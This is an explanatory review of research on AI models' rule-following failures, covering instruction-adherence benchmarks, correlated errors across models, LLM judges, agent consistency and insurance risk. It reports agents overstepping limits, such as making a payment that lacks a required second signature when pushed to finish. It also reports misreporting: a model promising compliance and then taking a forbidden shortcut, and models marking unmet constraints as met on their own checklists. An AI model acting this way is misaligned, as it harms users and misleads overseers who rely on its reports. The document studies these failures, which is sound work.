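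| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Where older models had failed, Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in its own compact notation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

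Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. But if practice was enough to overcome the failures, they were still not a permanent limit.

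The companies haven't disclosed everything they changed between May and November, so we can't tell from the scores whether better training, more computing power or a new design made the difference. We also can't tell whether all three errors have disappeared. To check, researchers would have to write down the three errors in advance, then look for them in the games that the new models still lose on the standard setup.

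## Do models break the same rules every time?

Models are only partly consistent in which rules they break. Some models break a particular rule on nearly every attempt, and models from different companies tend to do poorly on the same rules. But much rule-breaking changes from one run to the next. An average compliance rate doesn't separate these patterns, so a tester has to look at which rules a model breaks and in what circumstances.

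### What counts as following a rule

Here, a model follows a rule if its behaviour tracks the stated rule across cases, including those where the rule conflicts with the model's habits or with finishing the task. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to write its reports in English and not to pay invoices that lack a second signature. If the agent would write in English anyway, its English reports are not evidence that it follows the first rule. An invoice without a second signature does test the second rule, because the agent can finish the job only by breaking the rule.

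Running a model without a rule shows what it does by habit. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told coding agents to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, three Claude models wrote 1,669 functions and never used the comment, so every use of it in the other sessions was a response to the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did most of the coding, complied in 45.1% to 84.4% of functions, depending on the task.

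In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to hundreds of rules. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and ran every task three times. To find the rules that opposed the models' habits, they left rules out and observed what nine models did, using earlier labels where they lacked this evidence. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on these rules than it did overall. Because these rules supplied about half of the marks, the average gap between them and the other rules was about twice as large, roughly 12 points. A compliance rate that includes rules a model would have obeyed anyway therefore overstates how well it follows rules.

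The marks are not very reliable. GPT-5.2 helped make about 87% of them, and when Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, the two models agreed on only 62% of 116 marks. But GPT-5.2's judgements can't be the only cause of the shortfall on rules that opposed habit, because the shortfall was larger, at 13 points, in the marks that programs made alone.

### Two models with the same compliance rate

Suppose we test two models on the same 100 cases. The first has a 5% chance of breaking a given rule on each case. The second always breaks it on the same 5 cases and never on the other 95.

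| | 5% risk on every case | Certain failure on 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 95% | 95% |
| Cases with at least one failure in ten runs | about 40 | 5 |
| Cases that fail in all ten runs | almost certainly none | 5 |
| Compliance if half of the work is like the 5 cases | 95% | 50% |

The models are easy to tell apart after ten runs but not after one, since each will fail about five times in a single run. The last row matters most to someone who relies on the model, because the second model's 95% holds only while the mix of cases stays the same.

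Models do sometimes fail as selectively as the second model. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open each file individually instead of processing the files in a batch. They never did so in 60 runs. In all ten of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4 promised to comply and then took the shortcut. Compliance was 97% for an instruction to keep an audit trail but 4% for one to mask private data. The three rates average 34%, which is not close to any of them. Ten runs per model is a small sample, but the combined results from all six leave little doubt about the pattern.

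Shin's explanation is that training rewards what a model writes, not how it does the work. The experiments don't measure those rewards. They do show that the rule-breaking depended on an available shortcut, since removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance on the file task to about 75%. The models could open the files one at a time, but removing the means of breaking a rule doesn't test whether a model follows it. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

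Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, found a similar contrast within a single list of rules. They asked seven older models to write short business texts, such as marketing emails, while following up to 20 rules at a time from a pool of 21. DeepSeek-R1 8B followed the 21 rules 86% of the time on average, but it followed the rule to organise the text into lists with dashes only 7% of the time. Qwen3 8B followed that rule 34% of the time, and two Llama models followed it 97% and 99% of the time, so the rule was possible to follow. DeepSeek's average was therefore a poor guide to its performance on this rule.

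### Which rules account for most failures

A count of failures can also suggest a weakness that isn't there. Huang and colleagues sorted the 8,440 failures in their study by what each rule required.

| What the rule does | Times tested | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 77.1% | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
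| States a preference | 1,867 | 175 | 2.1% | 9.4% |

The 77.1% comes almost entirely from how often each kind of rule came up, with very little due to a tendency to leave things out. Most of the rules required an action, so agents had far more chances to break one of those. Setting preferences aside, rules requiring an action would account for 76.4% of the failures if agents had failed at the same rate on every kind of rule. The actual figure was 78.7%.

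Some differences remain after this correction. Agents obeyed rules about the form of their output, such as which language to answer in, 70.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for limits on quantity. Of the 12 models, 11 complied least with output rules.

The three runs of each task also show roughly how much scores vary by chance. A model's best and worst scores on the same task differed by 15.6 points on average. Each run contained about 17 marks, so this is a difference of nearly three rules, though some of it may come from the judge.

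### What models share and what they don't

For each pair of models, Huang and colleagues also compared how often the two models obeyed each rule. The correlation averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.83, so models tended to break the same rules most often, but some pairs were much more alike than others. Part of the agreement may come from unclear rules or from GPT-5.2's mistakes as judge.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found that every model it tested failed to obey all the rules in a long list. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked each rule. The table shows the share of replies that obeyed every rule, with 160 replies per cell.

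| Model | 10 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

An all-or-nothing score falls quickly as rules are added, even when a model obeys most of them. If a model had an independent 95% chance of obeying each of 80 rules, fewer than 2% of its replies would obey them all. So the zero scores of all five models don't by themselves show a shared weakness.

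But a constant rate of small slips doesn't explain the results either. Sonnet 5's 93.8% with ten rules corresponds to about 99.4% per rule, and at that rate about 60% of its replies to 80 rules would have been perfect, but none was. Its chance of breaking a given rule must have risen as the list grew. Eliav also scored the replies on just the five rules that appeared in every list, which set the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. Success on these five fell to around zero by 80 rules. Nearly every reply to 80 rules therefore broke at least one of the same five, although the published rates don't show which. Fitting dozens of required words into an essay may make its word limit much harder to meet.

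The placement of rules affects models differently. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Gemini also did much worse when the rules were in paragraphs or a table. Many of those replies contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model checking its rules.

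A rule's position in the list also affects how often models follow it. Purpura and colleagues found that the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed later ones more often. The first result is weaker evidence than the second because only the longest lists have a twentieth rule, and compliance was lower in long lists. Early rules would therefore seem to be followed more often even if order had no effect. List length can't explain why three models did better on later rules.

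### Breaking a rule while able to restate it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026; originally titled *Models Recall What They Violate*) tests whether models break rules because they lose track of them. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as resource limits. Over six turns, a simulated user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a side conversation to restate the constraints, and the models did so almost perfectly. The brief was still in the conversation, so the test shows that the constraints were available to the models, not that they had memorised them.

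The table shows the share of runs in which the model could restate the constraints but broke or stretched at least one in its final proposal.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
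| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges disagree so much because most proposals were close to the line between passing and failing. Both judges scored compliance from 0 to 4, and anything below 4 counted as a failure. About 85% of the scores were 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge would turn many passes into failures. Of the failures Opus found, 91% were constraints that a proposal had stretched rather than clearly broken. The judges agree that GPT-5.4 did best, but not on which model did worst.

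The two judges agree much more closely on the effect of pressure. For each model, their estimates of how much the score changed from a single request to six turns of pressure differed by at most 0.18. Opus scored Llama 0.70 lower under pressure and Sonnet 0.64 lower, but GPT-5.4 almost the same. Human raters, who didn't know which model or condition they were rating, found a violation in 7.7% of the single-request proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The effect of pressure is therefore well supported, but the percentages in the table depend heavily on the judge.

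Like Eliav's measure, these percentages count a run as a failure if it misses even one constraint. Llama failed in 93.4% of runs by Opus's scores, but a check of each constraint separately found only 15.2% unmet. Proposals broke or stretched resource limits most often (19.8%) and prohibitions least often (2.5%). On their own checklists, five commercial models marked 223 of 229 unmet constraints as met and flagged none.

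#### When the rule blocks the task

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 97 office scenarios where they can complete the task only by breaking a rule. In one, a research payment needs two signatures but has only one. The approvers are away, so an agent that obeys the rule has to stop and report that the work is incomplete.

The researchers tested 12 open models with and without what they call persistence. With it, the agent had instructions to keep going until the task was completely done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated the same rule.

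Few of the models were close to the averages. Without persistence, six models broke the document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With persistence, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the agent had displayed the rule before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning.

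Lee and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so gpt-oss-120b's 89.7% violation rate could mean that it always breaks the rule on about nine tasks in ten, or that it has about a nine-in-ten chance of breaking it on any task. Their data show some sign of chance variation. In 439 matched pairs of runs, a model broke the rule only with persistence. Given the overall rates, about 85 other pairs must have had a violation only in the run without persistence. The instructions to keep going clearly added violations, but they didn't cause every violation in the runs that included them. Half of the 439 violations happened before the software had first sent the agent back, so the opening instructions were enough to produce many of them.

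### Rules that contradict learned expectations

A model may also be given a rule that contradicts what it has learned about how something normally works. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described penalty shoot-outs with five shots per team to 14 older models and asked which team had won. Under the ordinary rules, each hit scored a point and the higher score won. In other versions, misses scored instead, or the lower score won. Each version had 100 games.

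Gemma 2 27B was right 81% of the time under the ordinary rules and 48% of the time when misses scored points. GPT-4.1-mini made no mistakes in six of the seven versions, including the one where misses scored points. In the seventh, where the lower score won, it was right only 78% of the time. Two reasoning models were right every time.

A model that ignored the new rule and applied ordinary football scoring would still get about 25% of the games right. Hits and misses were equally likely, so about a quarter of the games were ties, and a tied game has the same result under either rule. Both Gemma and GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than this, so neither applied the ordinary rules throughout. If all of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes came from reverting to the ordinary rules, it did so in about 29% of games.

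Ties could serve as a control, because a model that slips back into the ordinary rules still gets them right, so mistakes on ties must have another cause. Albright and colleagues report only how many answers were right, and they caution that the models may have been wrong by chance. Chance could explain many of Gemma's mistakes, since it also made many under the ordinary rules. It does not explain well why GPT-4.1-mini made 22 mistakes in one version and none in 600 games of the others. But with three worked examples in the prompt, the same model was right 98% of the time when the lower score won, so even this failure depended on the prompt.

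### Is the model following an unstated rule?

A model that breaks a rule in a regular way may be following a different, unstated rule, but it need not be. The schoolchild with the subtraction bug does seem to be following one. One could argue that random slips can't explain why all 12 models in *Unfinished-Bench* broke document rules more often than user-stated ones, and that the models must therefore follow an unstated rule, such as "put the user's words above everything else".

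The first step is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because regular failures can come from a lack of skill or from a clash between stated rules. When Purpura and colleagues asked for text within a certain range on a readability formula, DeepSeek-R1 8B succeeded only 42% of the time, perhaps because it couldn't judge the readability of its own text. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral tended to miss the range when they used the required keywords, presumably because the keywords made the text harder to read. Neither explanation works well for *Unfinished-Bench*, where an agent could obey by stopping.

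Even where an unstated rule is plausible, several different rules may fit the same record. In the 100-case example, the five cases that always fail might all be refunds over $1,000 requested by new customers. "Ignore the rule for refunds" and "ignore the rule above $1,000" would then fit the record equally well.

*Unfinished-Bench* has the same problem. When the user stated the rule, three things changed together. The rule came from the user, it came at the start, and it said which items it covered. When the rule was in a document, the agent found it during the work and had to learn from its tools whether it applied. At least three unstated rules therefore fit the results, and new cases could separate them:

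| New case | "Put the user's words first" | "Put the earliest text first" | "Obey only rules that name the item" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states the rule and names the item halfway through | Obeys | Breaks the rule | Obeys |
| A file loaded at the start states the rule and names the item | Breaks the rule | Obeys | Obeys |
| The user states the rule at the start without naming the item | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks the rule |

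A small experiment by Huang and colleagues casts some doubt on all three. They gave nine older models pairs of contradictory style rules from different sources. Rules in the system prompt, project files and the user's message won about equally often, and more often than rules in descriptions of tools and reusable skills. If models favored the user's words, the user's message should have beaten the project files. If they favored the earliest text, the user's message should have lost because it came last. If only a rule's specificity mattered, its source should have made no difference. But the conflicts were over style and didn't involve an unfinished task, and only six of the nine models showed the exact order.

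The best support for an unstated rule would be correctly predicting both new violations and new cases of obedience before the runs, then testing those predictions with the same protocol as any other failure pattern. "The model breaks rules" would correctly predict every violation in the table above but get every case of obedience wrong. A rule with enough exceptions can fit any past record, but exceptions added to match old cases don't help predict new ones.

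In McMillan's sessions, agents often left out the "// @tracked" comment, but they seem to have had a tendency that varied with the task rather than a second, unstated rule. In two of the coding tasks, they added the comment to fewer and fewer components, the reusable parts of a web page, as a session went on. The rate fell from 66% to 24% in one task and from 98% to 14% in the other, while it stayed high for page and layout files. Those two tasks alone might suggest a rule of tagging pages and layouts but no longer tagging components. In a third task, which added a login system, the rate for components fell from 90% to 55% and then rose again to 84%. After the first omission in a session, agents still added the comment to 55% of later functions.

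## Can repetition or a second model catch a systematic failure?

Repetition can catch a failure only if the wrong answer sometimes changes. A second model usually helps more than another run, but it can't catch a mistake that it also makes, and models share so many errors that it helps less than people tend to expect. The most dependable checks don't use another model's answer, but most require someone to know what the failure is.

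### Matching the remedy to the error

Suppose a model leaves out the minus sign and answers 14 to 38 − 52 on every run. A majority vote over those runs also gives 14, so repetition doesn't reveal the error. A short program can catch it without doing the subtraction, by checking that the answer is negative whenever the second number is larger. Mentioning negative answers in the prompt might also help, and further training largely removed this error in the models that Jobanputra and colleagues tested.

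| Kind of error | Running the model again | Asking a different model | A rule in code, a changed prompt or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes from run to run | Usually helps | Usually helps | Has no clear pattern to target |
| One model repeats it, and people know about it | Doesn't help | Helps | Works best |
| One model repeats it, and nobody knows about it | Doesn't help | Helps, because the models disagree | Has no known target |
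| Many models share it, and people know about it | Doesn't help | Rarely helps | Works best |
| Many models share it, and nobody knows about it | Doesn't help | Rarely helps | Has no known target |

Where a rule is precise enough to program, enforcing it in code is the strongest of the three targeted remedies. Agents often break written rules that they can restate, but software that blocks any payment without a second signature works whether or not the agent follows the rule. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, on the platforms where banks build agents, forbidden kinds of action should be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". Code is less useful for enforcing a rule against misleading financial advice, because a program can't easily tell whether a paragraph is misleading.

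Changing the prompt or retraining the model covers more kinds of error, but either can unintentionally alter other behaviour. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend retesting the affected parts of a system after any change to its prompt, model or tools, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

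m² + φ × m(1 − m),

where m is the share that each checker misses and φ is the correlation between their misses. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, measured the correlation between the failures of four small open models on programming tasks. It averaged 0.41, and ranged from 0.29 for working out a program's input to 0.52 for writing programs. At 0.41, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 0.01 + 0.41 × 0.09, or about 4.7%.

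| Each checker misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, φ = 0.29 | Both miss, φ = 0.41 | Both miss, φ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8.6% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.52% |

The second checker is still worth having, since it cuts the missed faults by about half. But assuming independence understates the number of faults that get past both checkers, and the error grows as the checkers improve, from a factor of 4.7 at a 10% miss rate to about 42 at 1%. When the first checker misses a fault, the chance that the second also misses it is m + φ(1 − m), which never falls below φ, however good the checkers are.

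These figures are only a guide, because Faisal and colleagues measured how often models failed to solve the same tasks, not how often they overlooked the same faults in someone else's work. Finding a fault may be easier than avoiding it, or the models may overlook different faults. Anyone who relies on two checkers should plant known faults and count how many both miss.

More checkers may add little. Suppose every checker misses the same 4.4% of faults and independently misses 5.9% of the rest. Each checker then misses about 10% of faults, and any two both miss about 4.7%, as before. Three checkers would all miss about 4.4%, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent, and a hundred checkers would still miss the same 4.4%. Extra checkers would keep helping if the correlation arose because some faults were harder to spot than others, but none were impossible to spot.

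Running one checker twice is usually worse than using two different ones. If the checker misses the same 10% of faults on every run, the correlation between its runs is 1 and the second run catches nothing new. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn engineers not to multiply the agents' failure rates as if the failures were independent.

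### Independently written programs

Engineers had discovered the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes a vote. This protects against programming errors only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But 1,255 inputs each made two or more programs fail, about ten times as many as would be expected from the programs' individual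 failure rates if their failures were independent.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that the task was small, and that the experiment lacked the strict development rules of a real project. These objections limit how far the numbers apply to professional software, but they don't justify assuming that versions fail independently, which engineers should not have done without evidence. The result also doesn't show that extra versions are useless, because far more inputs caused only one program to fail than caused several to fail.

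Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no misunderstanding. Faisal and colleagues point to a 1985 theory by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, in which some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 99% of inputs never cause trouble, and each program independently fails on 7% of the remaining 1%. Every program then has a failure rate of 0.07%, but any two will fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all inputs. Hard tasks may likewise explain part of the 0.41 correlation between language models.

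### Borrowed advice

Faisal and colleagues measured the correlation while studying a different remedy, adding lessons from a model's errors to its prompt. They ran each of the four models with and without a reasoning stage and collected the tasks on which reasoning changed the result. They used GPT-5.4-mini to diagnose what made the difference in each case and GPT-5.4 to condense the diagnoses into general advice, which added about 56 tokens to the prompt.

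In one task, a model had to predict what would happen when a program compared each item in a list with zero. The list contained an empty string, which Python can't compare with a number in this way, so the program would stop with a type error. The model originally predicted no error, but it gave the right answer when advised to check the type of each value before each operation.

Without the reasoning stage, advice drawn from a model's own errors improved its score on new tasks in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was in predicting errors, where Qwen3-4B's score rose from 44.7% to 56.2%. Changing the prompt can therefore reduce a known weakness, although most of the gains were modest.

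The researchers then gave each model advice drawn from another model's errors. Over 228 evaluations, the advice fixed an average of 21.3% of the failures that both models shared and 47.3% of those that only the recipient had made. If models fail in the same ways, the advice should have helped most with the shared failures.

| Task | Shared failures rescued | Other failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
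| Writing programs | 13.1% | 48.6% |
| Predicting errors | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| Predicting inputs | 30.1% | 52.3% |
| Predicting outputs | 22.7% | 48.6% |

The advice itself accounts for only some of these rescues. Each model answered once with each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, so some failures would have become successes on a second try without any advice. On predicting inputs, the borrowed advice appeared to rescue at least 30% of failures, yet the average score fell by 0.7 points, so slightly more answers must have changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

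The comparison is still useful for judging retries. Rescues happened less than half as often when both models had failed, regardless of whether the advice or a new random draw caused them. Shared failures probably include more of the hardest tasks, and advice from a model that failed the same task may contain no useful lesson. Faisal and colleagues suggest letting models run their code and see the results, which would give them information that neither model had.

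### When one model judges another

Many developers have one model grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of using the judge's own answers as the answer key. For each company on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the most accurate model as the judge and counted another model's answer as correct whenever it matched the judge's. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

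Both errors occur because the judge scores answers against its own. It gives full marks to a wrong answer that matches its own and none to a right answer that differs. In the invented example below, the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Weaker model, different company | Weaker model, same company | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Right, and the judge agrees | 55 | 55 | 76 |
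| Wrong, and the judge gives the same wrong answer | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 69 | 80 |
| Inflation | +4 | +9 | −10 |

The true gap between the strongest and weakest models is 30 points, but the judge's scores show a gap of 16 or 11. As a safety check, the judge would flag 31 of the 40 errors made by the weaker model from a different company, but only 26 of those made by the judge's relative. A weak judge gets harder to use as the model it checks improves. For the stronger model, it flags 6 of the 10 errors but also rejects 14 right answers, so most of its warnings are false alarms.

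In practice, judges usually read an answer and any accompanying reasoning, so they might notice a mistake they would have made themselves. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 other models, all now old. The models answered 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The judges marked the free answers without the answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its errors were to the judge's.

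Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could come from accuracy, since a model that gets more questions right tends to resemble a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, mostly lower for the larger judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

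The researchers call this affinity bias, comparing it to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge may show this bias without recognising or preferring similar models, simply because it believes the same wrong answers, as in Kim and colleagues' test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking only at questions the judge answers correctly by itself. If it still accepted more wrong answers from similar models on those questions, shared wrong beliefs couldn't be the reason.

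A judge model can let through many of the errors it is most needed to catch. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure each judge's error rate separately for each model it grades. The same approach can find shared errors that nobody has described yet, but only if people check some of the cases on which the models agree. Suppose two models give the same wrong answer in 2% of cases. A random sample of 150 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors, while a sample drawn only from disagreements cannot include any.

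### Consistency and predictability in agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliable agents are separately from how often they succeed. Their outcome consistency, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, has a simple interpretation. If D is the chance that one of two runs on the same task succeeds and the other fails, then

outcome consistency = 1 − 2D.

An agent that fails a task every time never gives two different results, so D is 0 and its consistency on that task is 1, the same as for an agent that always succeeds. The measure is meant to describe only whether results repeat, leaving accuracy to show whether they are good.

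Together, the two numbers show how much a retry would help. If an agent's accuracy is a and its outcome consistency is C, the chance that a second run succeeds after a first run has failed is

(1 − C) / (4(1 − a)).

When an agent with 70% accuracy fails a task, the chance that a retry succeeds is 0% if C is 1, about 33% if C is 0.6, and 70% if C is 0.16. C is 0.16 when the agent has the same 30% chance of failing every task. A retry is useful only if someone can tell that the first run failed.

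Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent took the same kinds of action on each run, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its costs varied. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Agents tended to take similar actions but in different orders. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Using only five runs makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are, since an agent that randomly succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

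The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. The agents' stated confidence matched their measured performance much better on the 26 tasks than on the original 50. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from agents that were confident and right but were marked wrong because of errors in the tasks.

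Their measures of predictability test whether an agent's stated confidence could warn a user about a failure. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, then scored the answers in three ways:

- Calibration, here, is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate.
- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure.
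- The Brier measure is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One always says it is 70% confident, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which results to check. The other says it is 95% confident whenever it succeeds and 30% confident whenever it fails. It is less well calibrated, but its ratings perfectly separate failures from successes. The second agent scores better on the Brier measure, at 0.97 against 0.79.

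Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has improved on the customer-service tasks and not on the research tasks. Discrimination matters more for a systematic failure, because an agent that confidently repeats the same mistake will give its own failed task a high rating.

### Is a predictable failure safer than a random one?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails on different tasks each time. Developers can debug the known failures and block the agent from those tasks. If a booking agent always misreads dates written as "Jan 15, 2027" but never those written as "2027-01-15", a few lines of code can convert every date before the agent sees it. If the agent instead misread 5% of dates at random, somebody would have to check all of them.

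The argument depends on knowing the trigger and being able to detect it before the agent acts, and high consistency guarantees neither. An agent may fail the same 30 test tasks on every run, but if nobody works out what those tasks have in common, nobody can tell which new tasks to keep away from it. If a supplier switches to the other date format overnight and nobody has noticed the agent's problem with dates, every booking with that supplier will fail the next morning.

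A predictable failure is also easier to exploit. In one hypothetical case, an airline's agent skips the identity check when a caller volunteers a booking reference. This does no harm when the caller is the real customer, but anyone who guessed a reference could get past the check every time.

How much reliability a user needs also depends on who acts on the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts by itself.

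#### Many users, one fault

A repeatable fault becomes much more dangerous when thousands of users depend on the same model, or on models with the same fault. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI error. The expected total loss is $10 million a year whether the errors are independent or shared. If they are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If a single fault causes them all, the companies will lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other year.

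Even a weak correlation matters at this scale. The standard deviation of the number of companies affected is

√(n p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where n is the number of companies, p is each one's chance of a loss and ρ is the correlation between any two. With independent errors it is 3.1 companies. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to 10.4, and a correlation of 0.1 to 31.6. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly occur at different times, so it is poorly suited to such faults.

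*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, warns that losses can spread in two ways, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026). Concentration risk arises when many organisations rely on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so that one outage affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architectures or decision logic, even without a common supplier.

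Correlation risk is harder to detect because there may be no single breakdown. The systems keep running, and the pattern appears only gradually in complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits against organisations that seem unconnected. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that the insurer Zurich concluded in a study that using several AI providers can give companies a false sense of security.

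The warning is based on 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026. Zurich commissioned the study, and 36 of the interviewees were its own executives. The interviews show what people in the industry fear, but they don't measure how often separate systems cause losses together. Large comparisons of models give better evidence that different companies' models share errors. However, they mostly use test questions, and nobody can convert a correlation on a science test directly into a probability of simultaneous insurance claims.

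Martin Eling, also of St. Gallen, reaches a similar conclusion in a separate study described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He considers operational errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses. Failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure. A predictable fault can belong to either group, depending on how many users it reaches before someone identifies it.

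Buying from several suppliers protects against an outage at one of them, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ, and two suppliers may use the same underlying model. Levi explains in *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the Zurich report advises companies to find out which models their suppliers use. It also advises them to check whether they could reverse an AI system's decisions, replace the system, or switch it off without stopping essential work. These precautions don't require anyone to predict the fault, so they are among the few that also help against a shared error nobody has discovered.
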